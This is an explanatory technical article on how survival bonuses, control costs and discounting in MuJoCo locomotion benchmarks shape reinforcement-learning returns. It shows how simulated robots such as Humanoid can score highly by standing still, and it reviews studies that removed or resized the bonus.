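# Survival bonuses and control costs in standard locomotion benchmarks for reinforcement learning

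## What the standard locomotion rewards add together

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. When the decisions are amounts of torque rather than moves in a game, researchers call the problem continuous control. For about ten years, they have compared continuous-control algorithms on a small set of simulated robots that hop, walk, run or swim. The Farama Foundation, which now maintains these robots, says they appear in hundreds if not thousands of academic papers. Such a paper typically has one plot per robot, with one curve per algorithm showing the total reward the robot collected.

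The total score includes a reward for speed and, on most of the robots, a reward for not having fallen over. It also includes deductions for effort and sometimes for hard contact with the ground. A reader who sees "3,000 on Hopper" therefore can't tell from the number alone how far the robot hopped.

### Robots, episodes and returns

The robots move inside MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), a physics engine that computes how jointed bodies move and what happens when they touch the ground. DeepMind acquired the engine in 2021 and made it open source in 2022, according to the Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* page. OpenAI packaged the robots in a library called Gym in 2016. *Gymnasium* (2024) describes Gym's maintained successor, which still includes them. Each robot, together with its reward and rules, forms an environment with a version number, currently v5, as in Ant-v5.

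Six of the environments are relevant here, and the Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, *Walker2D*, *Half Cheetah*, *Ant*, *Humanoid* and *Swimmer* pages specify them in detail. Hopper is a single leg with a torso on top and three motorised joints, confined to a vertical plane. Walker2d adds a second leg. HalfCheetah also moves in a vertical plane, and has a front leg, a back leg and six motors. Ant is 75 cm tall and moves in three dimensions, with four legs and eight motors. Humanoid has arms, legs and 17 motors. Swimmer is a chain of three links in a viscous fluid. The models date from around 2012, and none resembles a robot that anyone would build now. The Farama Foundation itself calls them unrealistic.

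At each time step, the program reads the robot's joint angles and velocities and sends back an action, which is one torque command per motor. The simulator then advances the physics by a few hundredths of a second or less and returns new readings and a reward. The policy is the rule that turns readings into actions, and it is usually a neural network. A deterministic policy always gives the same action in the same state, while a stochastic policy draws its action at random from a learned distribution, which lets the robot discover movements it would not otherwise try.

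An episode is one run of the robot from a starting pose. It ends by termination if the robot falls or leaves its permitted range of states, and otherwise at the library's time limit, which is 1,000 steps by default. The return, which is the number shown in the plots, is the sum of the rewards over one episode. In *OpenAI Gym*, the white paper that introduced the library, Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016) defined an algorithm's final performance as the average reward per episode once learning is complete.

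During training, most algorithms use a slightly different quantity, in which a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is just below 1. With the common choice of 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for 37% of its value and one 500 steps ahead for less than 1%. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) gives the rule of thumb that an action's effects drop out of the calculation after 1/(1−γ) steps. For γ = 0.99 that is 100 steps, or 0.8 seconds of simulated time in Hopper and 5 seconds in Ant. Discounting makes learning less noisy, but it also changes the objective, as *Making Reinforcement Learning Work on Swimmer* (2022) points out, so the quantity an algorithm trains on can differ from the one reported.

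Some methods, such as evolution strategies, don't discount rewards. These perturb the policy's parameters, run whole episodes with each perturbed copy, and move the parameters toward the copies with higher returns, using only the total reward from each episode. With or without discounting, the programmer specifies the robot's task only through the reward function, so its exact terms matter a good deal.

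### The formula and its weights

In its fullest form, which Ant and Humanoid have, the reward at each step is

reward = survival bonus + forward reward − control cost − contact cost

A composite reward combines a task term with several auxiliary terms. The survival bonus (called the healthy reward in the code and the alive bonus in older papers) is a constant that the robot earns for every step on which it has not fallen. The forward reward is the task term. It is a weight times the robot's forward speed in metres per second, calculated as the distance moved forward during the step divided by the step's duration, and it is negative if the robot moves backwards. The control cost is a weight times the sum of the squared actions, so one motor at full torque is penalized four times as much as one at half torque. The contact cost is a weight times the sum of the squared external forces on the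 body.

The Farama Foundation's documentation gives these defaults for version 5:

| Robot | Survival bonus | Speed weight | Control weight | Contact weight | What counts as a fall | Standing-still return before costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | none | torso at 0.7 m or lower, or tilted by 0.2 radians (11°) or more | 1,000 |
| Walker2d | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | none | torso height outside 0.8–2.0 m, or tilt above 1 radian (57°) | 1,000 |
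| HalfCheetah | none | 1 | 0.1 | none | nothing; the episode always runs to the time limit | 0 |
| Ant | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | torso height outside 0.2–1.0 m | 1,000 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 1.25 | 0.1 | 0.0000005 | torso height outside 1.0–2.0 m | 5,000 |
| Swimmer | none | 1 | 0.0001 | none | nothing; the episode always runs to the time limit | 0 |

Hopper, Walker2d and Ant episodes also end when state values go out of bounds, which mostly catches simulations that have become numerically unstable. The contact cost weights are small because contact forces can be very large. Ant's code clips each force component to between −1 and 1 before squaring it, which keeps the total contact cost below 0.04 per step. Humanoid's contact cost is also capped. Some of these terms changed or disappeared without notice between versions, so an older score may have been computed with a different reward.

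The last column gives the standing-still return, which is the return of a robot that stays upright in place until the time limit. It is calculated as 1,000 steps multiplied by the survival bonus, which is 5 points per step for Humanoid and 1 point for the others. The true figure is a little lower because holding a pose takes some torque, which adds a control cost. The standing-still return is the natural zero point for scores on these four robots, but papers seldom report it.

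Forward rewards also convert distance into points at different rates for different robots, so their returns don't share a unit even when the formulas look identical. Each step's reward is the speed weight times distance divided by duration, so the sum over an episode is the total distance times the speed weight, divided by the duration of one step. Hopper's steps last 0.008 seconds, so it earns 125 points per metre, as does Walker2d. Humanoid earns about 83 points per metre, Swimmer 25, and HalfCheetah and Ant only 20. Hopper therefore earns a thousand points of forward reward by travelling 8 metres, while Ant has to travel 50.

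The same arithmetic converts the survival bonus into a speed. In Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, the bonus for one step equals the forward reward for moving at 1 metre per second during that step. In Humanoid, it equals the forward reward for moving at 4 metres per second, which is the bonus of 5 divided by the forward reward weight of 1.25.

Without the control cost, a Hopper that stands motionless for the full 1,000 steps scores 1,000. A Hopper that moves forward at 3 metres per second for 250 steps and then falls also scores 1,000, with 250 points from the survival bonus and 750 from the forward reward. Their returns are identical even though the second Hopper covered 6 metres and the first covered none.

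The survival bonus also contributes to high scores, though it makes up a smaller share of them. The Farama Foundation's Hopper page lists a reward threshold of 3,800. A Hopper that reaches it in a full-length episode gets 1,000 points from the bonus and about 2,800 from travelling roughly 22 metres in 8 seconds. It could have earned the bonus, which is more than a quarter of its score, without hopping.

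### Where the terms came from

The hopping robot predates its use in reinforcement learning. In *Infinite-Horizon Model Predictive Control for Periodic Tasks with Contacts*, Erez, Tassa and Todorov (2011) used model predictive control to move a simulated hopper. This method uses a model of the physics to keep replanning the robot's next movements as it goes. Their hopper could recover from virtually any push. The Farama Foundation traces Humanoid to a paper by the same three researchers on a related planning technique. Unlike this kind of planner, a reinforcement learning algorithm starts without knowledge of how the body works. Its first movements are random, and they soon make a one-legged robot fall.

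Four years later the rewards had most of their present form. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which introduced a widely used training algorithm, Swimmer's reward was forward speed minus 0.00001 times the squared joint effort. Hopper's reward added a bonus of +1 for every step in a non-terminal state. The walker's reward also included a penalty for strong foot impacts, to produce a smooth walk instead of a hopping gait. Schulman and colleagues then gave formulas with all four terms for their three-dimensional robots. The biped's reward was forward speed plus 0.2 per step, minus 0.00001 times the squared torques and 0.00001 times the squared impact forces. The reward for the quadruped, the direct ancestor of Ant, was forward speed plus 0.05 per step, with weights of 0.000001 on the torque penalty and 0.001 on the impact penalty.

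"High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation" explains that the constant bonus encourages longer episodes, because otherwise the squared penalties might lead to a policy that ends each episode as fast as it can. Suppose, for example, that an untrained robot makes no headway and loses 0.1 per step to the effort and impact penalties. Its return is −100 if it stays up for 1,000 steps but −1 if it falls after 10, so an algorithm that maximises return will learn to fall. With a bonus of 0.2 per step, the two returns become +100 and +1, and the robot has a reason to stay upright long enough to learn to walk.

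This is reward shaping, which means adding terms to the reward to make a task easier to learn. The added terms may change which behaviour is best, so that the robot learns to collect them instead of doing the task. As Schulman and colleagues recount, Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that one form of shaping is safe. A programmer can pick any function Φ of the state and add γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to every reward without altering the optimal policy. Over the episode, each later state's Φ is added once and subtracted once, at matching discounts, so the only term left is the starting state's Φ, which no policy can influence.

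A survival bonus does not qualify as potential-based shaping in an environment where falling ends the episode. To produce a constant bonus b on every ordinary step, Φ would have to equal −b/(1−γ) in every upright state. Φ must also be zero once the episode has ended for the shaping terms to cancel, so the step on which the robot falls would have to give a reward of b/(1−γ), or 100 bonuses at γ = 0.99. That reward would exactly offset the future bonuses the robot loses by falling. The benchmarks give no such reward, and adding one would defeat the purpose of the bonus, which is to change the optimal policy by discouraging falls. HalfCheetah and Swimmer never terminate, so a constant bonus there would add the same amount to every policy's return and leave their ranking unchanged.

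*Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2016) introduced rllab, a suite of 31 tasks that includes locomotion tasks for seven robots, all with the stated goal of moving forward as quickly as possible. The paper warned that early in training, when a robot can't get far without falling, it faces what appear to be local optima, which are policies that no small change improves although a very different policy would do better. It gave staying at the origin and diving slowly forward as examples. A survival bonus makes diving less attractive, but has the side effect of making staying put more attractive. The larger the bonus, the more a robot that has learned to stand could lose by falling when it first tries to step.

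So the size of the bonus matters, and it has not stayed the same. The table gives the bonus per step, with the standing-still return it implies in brackets:

| Robot | Schulman and colleagues, 2,000 steps | Duan and colleagues, 500 steps | Gymnasium v5, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | not included | 1 (500) | 1 (1,000) |
| Walker | not included | none (0) | 1 (1,000) |
| Ant | 0.05 (100) | 0.05 (25) | 1 (1,000) |
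| Humanoid | 0.2 (400) | 0.2 (100) | 5 (5,000) |

Ant's survival bonus is now 20 times its original value. Humanoid's is 25 times its original value, or 20 times relative to the speed weight, which rose from 1 to 1.25. In the original papers, a biped earned as much from walking at 0.2 metres per second as from staying upright, so the bonus was a small incentive. Humanoid must now move at 4 metres per second to earn as much from speed as from the bonus, which makes the bonus the main source of reward for all but a fast runner. Brockman and colleagues say they adapted a few of Gym's robot tasks from rllab, but their white paper gives no reward weights. The Farama Foundation's documentation lists the current values but doesn't explain the increase.

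The control weights also changed. Ant's rose from 0.000001 in 2015 to 0.005 in rllab and 0.5 in Gymnasium. These weights are much harder to compare than the bonuses, because Schulman and colleagues squared the joint torques, while Gymnasium squares a command limited to between −1 and 1. In Gymnasium, full torque on all eight of Ant's motors subtracts 4 points per step, four times the survival bonus.

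### From training aid to published score

The 2015 papers trained on the composite reward and also plotted it, which was easy because the algorithm computes it anyway. This made a constant for staying upright count as locomotion performance, though nobody seems to have decided that it should. Some researchers saw the problem at once. Alongside its results, *Trust Region Policy Optimization* notes that a score of −1 on the hopper and walker, the return for standing still, requires no forward velocity and indicates a policy that has learned to balance but not to walk (the plots show cost, so lower is better).

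The benchmark suites then made the training reward the standard measure of performance. Duan and colleagues scored each algorithm by its undiscounted return, averaged over every episode of training. In Gym, the function that advances the simulation returns a single reward, which is used for both training and evaluation. OpenAI also ran a website with a scoreboard for each environment. To keep results comparable, Brockman and colleagues promised a new version number for any change to an environment. They also asked users to submit a write-up and source code with their results, because they wanted peer review rather than a contest. But they gave very little attention to what the reward measured. *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018), which introduced a rival set of tasks with differently built rewards, called Gym's continuous-control domains the de facto benchmark of the field.

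There is a reasonable defence of the practice. An algorithm is meant to maximise its reward, and the return measures how well it does so. If the aim is to compare optimisers, whether the reward comes from running or from standing hardly matters, provided every algorithm faces the same function. Staying up is also arguably part of the task. The Farama Foundation describes Humanoid's goal as walking forward as fast as possible without falling over, and a score for speed alone would leave out the requirement not to fall.

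The defence covers the claim that one algorithm earns more reward than another, but not the claim that it walks better, which is how a sentence about "performance on Humanoid" naturally reads. To support that claim, somebody has to show that the exchange rate between a second upright and a metre travelled reflects what people want from a walking robot. The 20-fold drift in that rate suggests that nobody was defending any particular value. The direct alternative is a task metric, which measures the intended behaviour itself, such as distance travelled, mean speed or the share of episodes without a fall. Gymnasium already reports the robot's position and each reward term alongside the sum, so collecting the data takes no extra work.

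The added terms raise two separate questions. The first is whether they help a robot learn to walk or keep it at some other behaviour that gives enough reward. The second is how well a finished policy's return indicates how the robot moves, and whether algorithms would rank the same by distance or speed as by return. A bonus may be what gets a Humanoid to walk and still make return a poor measure of movement, because it can also supply most of the score of a Humanoid that stays in place.

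## The Humanoid that earns 5,000 points by standing still

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, looked for the simplest method that could solve the standard locomotion benchmarks. They thought the field's algorithms had become so complicated that researchers struggled to reproduce each other's results. Salimans and colleagues had already simplified training by using an evolution strategy, and Rajeswaran and colleagues had shown that a simpler, linear policy was enough. A linear policy computes each motor command as a weighted sum of the robot's sensor readings, with no neural network. For Humanoid, that means a matrix of about 6,400 weights.

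Mania and colleagues combined the two ideas in a method they called augmented random search (ARS). It starts with every weight at zero and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a set of random changes to the weights.
2. For each change δ, run one episode with a small multiple of δ added to the weights and one with it subtracted. Call the two returns r₊ and r₋.
3. In some versions, keep only the changes whose better episode earned the most.
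4. Move the weights along each δ in proportion to r₊ − r₋. If adding δ earned 300 points and subtracting it earned 200, the weights move towards adding it.

ARS also divides each update by the standard deviation of the returns, because a small change to a good Humanoid policy can make the robot fall early and lose thousands of points. Finally, it rescales every sensor reading by its running mean and standard deviation, a step that Humanoid needed. Recht (2018) reported on his blog that a plainer version of the search had reached the usual reward thresholds on the other five robots, but that his students couldn't get Humanoid to do anything interesting.

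Under the default rewards, the search found policies that made the robots stand still for a thousand steps. Mania and colleagues say these policies are likely local optima, because the survival bonus discourages the falls a robot has to risk before it learns to walk. The passage gives no count of the runs that ended this way.

They subtracted the survival bonus during training. Without it, a motionless Humanoid earns slightly less than zero, so a policy that stumbles forward for a metre can score higher. They evaluated policies with Gym's default rewards, which include the bonus, so the scores stayed comparable with those in other papers.

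With this change, the best Humanoid policy had an average return of 11,600, which Mania and colleagues believed was the highest in the literature. The survival bonus can account for at most 5,000 of those points. At about 83 points per metre, the other 6,600 require at least 79 metres of forward travel in a 15-second episode, or 5.3 metres per second, so this robot was certainly running. The figure is the best result over three random seeds and every setting they tried, though. (A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run.)

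They repeated the training with 100 fresh seeds per robot to see how typical such a result was. The search succeeded about 70% of the time on every robot except Walker2d, where it succeeded only 20% of the time. On the seeds where Humanoid learned slowly, it also found odd gaits, hopping on one leg, walking backwards or moving in a swirling motion. The backward walkers were presumably facing away from the target direction, since they would have lost points by moving away from it.

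Without the bonus, the search therefore avoided one local optimum but could still get stuck in others. The return also doesn't show which of these gaits a policy uses. A one-legged hop at 2 metres per second earns the same forward reward as a normal walk at that speed.

### How far a Humanoid has to walk to score 6,000

Researchers often compare algorithms by how many episodes each one needs to reach a fixed return that they treat as solving the task. For Humanoid, Gu and colleagues set this threshold at 2,500, and Rajeswaran and colleagues set it at 5,280. Mania and colleagues objected that neither number is meaningful for locomotion, because a robot that stands still earns about 5,000 and can finish above 5,000 by toppling forward at the very end of the episode.

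They used 6,000 instead, as Salimans and colleagues had. That is better, but it is still a low bar. The same conversion from points to metres gives the least distance that each return guarantees:

| Average return | Points that the bonus can't explain | Least distance travelled | Mean speed over a full 15-second episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0 | 0 m | 0 m/s |
| 5,280 | 280 | 3.4 m | 0.2 m/s |
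| 6,000 | 1,000 | 12 m | 0.8 m/s |
| 11,600 | 6,600 | 79 m | 5.3 m/s |

These distances ignore the control and contact costs, so a robot would have to go a little further to offset them. A Humanoid can pass the 2,500 threshold by staying upright for 7.5 seconds, and the 5,280 threshold by shuffling forward a few steps. Reaching 6,000 requires moving forward, but a slow walk is enough.

A score of 6,000 also doesn't guarantee that the robot can stay on its feet. A Humanoid that runs at 3 metres per second earns 8.75 points per step before costs, so it reaches 6,000 after 686 steps and can fall over with almost a third of the episode left. A slow, stable walker and a fast runner that always falls can both pass the threshold.

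The problem is much worse for Humanoid than for the other robots. Mania and colleagues kept Rajeswaran and colleagues' thresholds of 3,120 points for Hopper, 4,390 for Walker2d and 3,580 for Ant. Standing still earns only about 1,000 points in each of these tasks. A Hopper has to travel at least 17 metres in 8 seconds to reach 3,120.

Raising the threshold left few published results to compare against. ARS needed 142,600 episodes on average to reach 6,000 on Humanoid. Mania and colleagues could only estimate, from published learning curves, that Rajeswaran and colleagues' method needed about 130,000. For TRPO, the algorithm from *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, they wrote "unknown". A reviewer for NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, didn't find the Humanoid comparison compelling and suggested adding other algorithms or dropping it.

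The conference version, *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning*, kept the comparison and criticized the field's methods more harshly. It says that current evaluation practice can't establish whether algorithms are solving the problems they are tested on. It also moved the reasons for removing the survival bonus to an appendix, so readers of the main text alone learn that the bonus was a problem but not what the robots did.

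### Returns near 1,000 in the comparison tables

Mania and colleagues applied the standing-still argument to Humanoid thresholds, but it also affects how one should read their own comparisons on the smaller robots. Their tables list the highest average return that each method reached within a fixed number of training steps. Most of the rival methods train neural networks by following an estimated gradient of the reward. These are TRPO, PPO, A2C, DDPG, SAC (soft actor-critic) and SQL (soft Q-learning). CEM, the cross-entropy method, is another kind of search over the policy's parameters. Here are the results for the three robots, split at the standing-still return of about 1,000:

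| Robot | Training steps | At or below 1,000 | Above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 million | A2C 900, CEM 500 | ARS 3,047, PPO 2,300, TRPO 2,000 |
| Hopper | 2 million | none | ARS 3,306, SAC 3,000, SQL 1,500, TRPO 1,250, DDPG 1,100 |
| Walker2d | 1 million | TRPO 1,000, A2C 900, ARS 894, CEM 800 | PPO 3,500 |
| Walker2d | 5 million | TRPO 800 | ARS 4,205, SAC 3,500, SQL 2,100, DDPG 1,600 |
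| Ant | 10 million | DDPG 200, TRPO 0 | SAC 2,500, ARS 2,072, SQL 2,000 |

Nine of the 25 returns are no better than what a motionless robot would get. On Walker2d after a million steps, only PPO clearly beats standing still. A2C scored 900 on that robot and CEM scored 800, but the difference doesn't show which of them walks better.

These numbers are rough. Mania and colleagues measured only the ARS values and read the others off the learning curves in the papers that introduced PPO and SAC, so a difference of 100 points may not be meaningful.

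A return near 1,000 doesn't prove that the robot stood still. ARS scored 894 on Walker2d after a million steps, although it had trained without the survival bonus and so had no incentive to stand still. A Walker2d that moves at 2 metres per second and falls after 298 steps gets the same score before costs, and so do many other combinations of speed and survival time. The mean across three seeds is also about 1,000 if one robot scores 3,000 and the other two fall immediately. On Ant, a return of 0 could come from a robot that tipped over at once, or from one that stayed up for the whole episode and lost its entire bonus to the control cost.

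The mean episode length would have resolved much of this. A reader who knows it can subtract the bonus and see what is left.

### Later evidence that robots get stuck standing

In *ClipUp*, Toklu, Liskowski and Srivastava (2020) introduced a way to control the size of each update in evolutionary search, and tested it with linear policies on Walker2d and Humanoid. Like Mania and colleagues, whom they cite, they report robots that stood still to collect the bonus, so they removed it. They also removed it from a harder Humanoid in PyBullet, a different physics simulator, where they used a small neural network and cut episodes to 200 steps because starting to walk is the hardest part.

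On the MuJoCo Humanoid, the policies trained by Toklu and colleagues scored over 6,000, which they call the official threshold for solving the task. Mania and colleagues had chosen that number as a less misleading alternative, and within two years it had become a standard. But Toklu and colleagues don't say, when they describe these runs, whether they put the bonus back for evaluation. A score of 6,000 guarantees 12 metres of travel if they did and 72 metres if they didn't. Removing the bonus fixes a training problem, but it makes the score ambiguous unless the paper also says which reward it reports.

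Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2022) describe this problem more clearly in *Multitask Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning with Long and Short Episodes*. Their Humanoid stood on the same spot until the episode ended, and they subtracted its bonus of 5 at every step. They trained neural networks with two hidden layers, so the problem isn't limited to linear policies. With the bonus excluded, their new method, NuEMT, averaged 345 after 40 million steps, and OpenAI-ES, the evolution strategy from Salimans and colleagues, averaged 137.

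Mania and colleagues' score of 11,600 includes the survival bonus and the score of 345 does not, so the two can't be compared directly. With the bonus, 345 would suggest that the robot fell over immediately. Without it, 345 points correspond to about 4 metres of forward travel before costs. That is still poor, and far less than 79 metres, but it is further than a Humanoid needs to go to pass the old 5,280 threshold.

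Zhang and colleagues kept the bonus on the other robots, and some of those results look suspicious. After 8 million steps on Hopper, OpenAI-ES had an average return of 1,178 over 20 runs, with a standard deviation of only 34. Halfway through training on Ant, it averaged 1,127 with a standard deviation of 58. The returns of twenty robots that ran and fell at different times would probably have varied much more. Hoppers that balance for the full 8 seconds and creep forward by a metre or so would score almost exactly the Hopper average. An average near 1,000 with so little variation is much better evidence of standing still than the average alone, but it isn't proof, because the paper gives no episode lengths for these runs.

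The remedy is now available for Stable-Baselines3, a widely used open-source library. Its *ARS* page documents a version of the algorithm with a setting called `alive_bonus_offset`, which adds a constant to every reward to cancel the survival bonus. A user would set it to −5 for Humanoid. The default is 0, so anyone who doesn't know about the problem trains with the bonus in place.

Some recent papers also shrink the survival bonus or omit it, though not always because a robot stood still. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) includes modified tasks in which the robot earns 2 points for each milestone of forward progress. These tasks add a very small survival reward to keep the behaviour from collapsing at the start, but progress remains the main source of reward. *Reset Dependence Is Embodied* (2026), which studies how training rules affect which robot bodies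 seem best, trains with PPO on forward speed minus a small control cost, with no survival bonus.

*On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides the most direct test of a smaller bonus. It treats speed, effort and survival as separate objectives, and it cuts Humanoid's bonus from 5 to 2 because the bonus was much larger than the other reward terms. It reports that SAC converged just as before on the original single-objective task, which suggests that SAC neither needed such a large bonus nor was held back by it. SAC trains a stochastic policy, the kind Mania and colleagues had guessed the bonus was meant to help, whereas ARS searches over deterministic ones. But a bonus of 2 still gives a motionless Humanoid as much reward per step as moving at 1.6 metres per second, so the result is weak evidence about what would happen with no bonus.

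## Walker2D trained with survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5

A survival bonus affects what a robot learns only because a fall ends the episode and the robot stops receiving the bonus. How strongly the bonus discourages falling depends on its size and on whether the algorithm discounts future rewards.

### The bonus as a fine for falling

Suppose a robot earns a bonus b on every step until it falls at step T. With a discount factor γ, those payments are worth

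b + γb + γ²b + … + γ^(T−1)·b = b/(1−γ) − γ^T·b/(1−γ)

The first term on the right is the value of the bonus to a robot that never falls. It is the same for every policy, so it can't change which policy is best. The second term is a penalty of b/(1−γ) for falling, discounted because the fall is T steps away. For an algorithm that maximises discounted reward, a bonus of b per step is therefore equivalent to no bonus and a one-off penalty of b/(1−γ) for falling. At γ = 0.99, the penalty is 100 points for a bonus of 1 and 500 points for a bonus of 5.

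In methods that don't discount, such as ARS, the penalty for falling is instead b for every step left before the time limit. A Humanoid that falls after 100 steps loses 4,500 points, while one that falls after 990 steps loses 50. Untrained robots fall early, so they incur the largest penalties.

A survival bonus doesn't change the optimal policy if the robot collects it whether or not it falls, as it would in HalfCheetah and Swimmer. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives the general condition that adding a constant to the reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged if all trajectories from a given state have the same length. Gymnasium lets users switch off termination in Walker2d, but in version 5 this no longer makes the bonus constant. According to the Farama Foundation, earlier versions gave the bonus on every step even if the robot had fallen, and version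 5 gives it only while the robot is upright.

### How long a Humanoid must run before it falls

A worked example shows how much the discount factor matters. The figures are calculated, not measured, using the default weights of Gymnasium's Humanoid-v5 and ignoring the control and contact costs.

A Humanoid running at 3 metres per second earns 8.75 points per step, while standing still for the whole episode earns 5,000 points. Without discounting, the runner has to stay up for 572 steps to earn more, which takes 8.6 seconds and covers 26 metres. With γ = 0.99, standing still is worth about 500 points, and running for T steps is worth 875 × (1 − 0.99^T). The runner passes 500 after 85 steps, or 1.3 seconds.

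The same calculation for other speeds and bonuses gives:

| Survival bonus | Speed | Steps needed to beat standing, undiscounted | Steps needed at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 m/s | 572 | 85 |
| 5 | 1 m/s | 801 | 161 |
| 1 | 3 m/s | 211 | 24 |
| 1 | 1 m/s | 445 | 59 |
| 0 | any forward speed | 1 | 1 |

A robot that has just learned to move is probably slow and unsteady. With the default bonus and no discounting, a Humanoid moving at 1 metre per second has to stay up for 80% of the episode to earn more reward than it would by standing still. This may partly explain why the reports of motionless Humanoids came from random search and evolution strategies, which don't discount. Those methods also differ from gradient-based ones in other ways, so this calculation alone can't show whether the lack of discounting contributed.

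Discounting creates the opposite problem, because it makes a short run that ends in a fall look better in training than in the published score. A Hopper that stands still for a full episode has the same undiscounted return as one that moves at 3 metres per second and falls after 250 steps, but at γ = 0.99 the discounted return is 100 for standing still and 368 for the run that ends in a fall.

*Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) proposes correcting such mismatches by changing the value that training assigns to the terminal state. When rewards are positive, that value should be lowered so that the robot avoids the terminal state. But in the Humanoid example, a fall 572 steps ahead is discounted to 0.3% of its value, so moving the break-even point back from 85 steps to 572 would take an extra penalty of more than 100,000 points.

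### What the three bonuses did

Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) measured the effect of the survival bonus directly in *Learning to Locomote*. They work in computer animation, where researchers usually design their own environments, and they wanted to know how much those design choices affect learning. They kept the algorithm fixed and varied features of the environment, including the starting pose, how episodes end, the control method and the survival bonus.

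The algorithm was TD3, which trains a deterministic policy and a second network, called the critic. The critic estimates the discounted future reward of each action, and training shifts the policy towards the actions with the highest estimates. Random noise added to the actions provides exploration. When the robot falls, the critic's training target includes the reward for that step but no future reward. This penalizes falling, because a robot that stays upright can still collect up to b/(1−γ) in discounted survival bonuses.

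The critic's target should treat a robot that is still upright at the time limit differently from one that has fallen. If the target omits future reward in both cases, the upright robot is penalized as if it had fallen. Reda and colleagues tested a correction that adds the critic's estimate of future reward at the time limit. It improved learning significantly, particularly on Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the limit more often.

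The bonus experiment used PyBullet's Walker2D, a two-legged robot like MuJoCo's Walker2d but with extra penalties in its reward, such as one for joints close to their limits. It was trained with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, using ten seeds for each. With the discount factor of 0.99, these bonuses correspond to a one-time penalty of 0, 100 or 500 points for falling. Every policy was then tested without the bonus, so a robot couldn't score points just for standing.

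The default bonus of 1 gave by far the best test reward. With no bonus, the walkers fell forward, and Reda and colleagues concluded that a basic walking gait had become too hard to discover. With a bonus of 5, the walkers balanced but never took a step.

The failures with bonuses of 0 and 5 are both consistent with the algebra. With no bonus, an untrained walker can earn some forward reward by falling forward, and it loses little future reward because it can't walk yet. A bonus of 1 increases the future reward it would lose by falling. With a bonus of 5, it would lose so much that trying a first step isn't worth the risk.

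This is good evidence that the size of the bonus matters and that both too little and too much can trap a robot, but much weaker evidence that 1 is the right size. The experiment included no bonuses between 0 and 1, so it can't show whether the 0.2 that Schulman and colleagues gave their biped in 2015 would have worked as well. The test reward also still combines speed with penalties, so it doesn't measure distance.

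### Standing still is easier with position targets

The same default bonus can cause the standing problem if the robot's motors work differently. In the standard benchmarks, the policy outputs torques. Many animation and robotics systems instead have it output a target angle for each joint, and a simple controller computes the torque:

torque = −k_p × (angle − target angle) − k_d × angular velocity

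The controller acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target and a damper that slows it down. The programmer sets the constants k_p and k_d by hand. To stand using torques, a policy has to keep reacting to the robot's movements. With position targets, it can output the same angles at every step and let the controller hold the pose.

Reda and colleagues found that this made training more prone to local optima, because a fixed set of targets is relatively easy to learn and the survival bonus rewards the resulting static posture. Walker2D was affected most. To counter this, they doubled the exploration noise for the other robots. For Walker2D, they began training from a wider range of starting poses, so that the policy couldn't rely on one static posture, and returned to the normal start after 180,000 steps.

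Position targets often sped up early learning but sometimes led to a lower final reward than torques. Reda and colleagues note that the benchmarks' rewards and starting poses were designed for torque control. A bonus of 1 therefore isn't a safe value even for this one robot and algorithm.

### Hoppers that jump as far as they can and fall

A survival bonus doesn't reliably prevent falling. In *Novel Policy Seeking with Constrained Optimization*, Sun, Peng and colleagues (2020) trained ten PPO policies on Hopper-v3 with the default settings, including the bonus of 1. They describe most of the policies as jumping as far as possible and then falling over.

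The mean return was 1,292, with a standard deviation of 650. Most of the Hoppers did almost the opposite of standing still, as the large spread suggests, although the mean is not far above the roughly 1,000 that standing still earns.

Discounting helps explain why a jump is attractive. If two Hoppers move at the same speed and one falls after 100 steps, the one that falls gets only 10% of the other's return over a full episode. At γ = 0.99, however, it gets 63% of the discounted value of a Hopper that never falls. Learning to land and jump again therefore adds much less to the training objective than to the published score.

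It still adds something, so jumping and falling is a local optimum rather than the best policy under this reward. Sun and colleagues showed this with a method for finding new behaviours. It trains policies one after another and ends a training episode early when the new policy acts too much like the earlier ones. The reward stays the same, but policies that copy the jump can no longer collect much of it. The ten Hoppers trained this way averaged 2,536, and all ten reached at least the median performance of the PPO group. Pictures of their movements show repeated jumps with different strides.

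PPO doesn't always get stuck like this. Mania and colleagues cite a published return of about 2,300 for PPO on Hopper, also after one million training steps. Sun and colleagues used a small network for Hopper, with hidden layers of 32 and 10 units, which may have contributed to their poor result.

### Learning to walk without the bonus

The main argument for the survival bonus is that some algorithms need it to learn to walk. Reda and colleagues go further and call it necessary, but another experiment with TD3 gave a different result.

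*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studied how robots can learn while obeying safety constraints. It proposed ending an episode as soon as the robot breaks a constraint. For Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid in MuJoCo, the constraint was not to fall, so this was the same as the benchmarks' normal termination rule. The paper compared training with and without this rule, using TD3 and a version of TD3 with a memory of recent steps.

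The survival bonus was removed during training to make the comparison fair. Without termination, every robot would collect the full bonus, even while lying on the ground, so the returns would differ even if the robots moved equally well.

Both algorithms learned to move on all three robots when falls ended the episode, but neither succeeded when it continued after a fall. Sun and colleagues attribute the failures to the number of states the robot has to explore, because without termination it spends much of its training in positions that are useless for walking.

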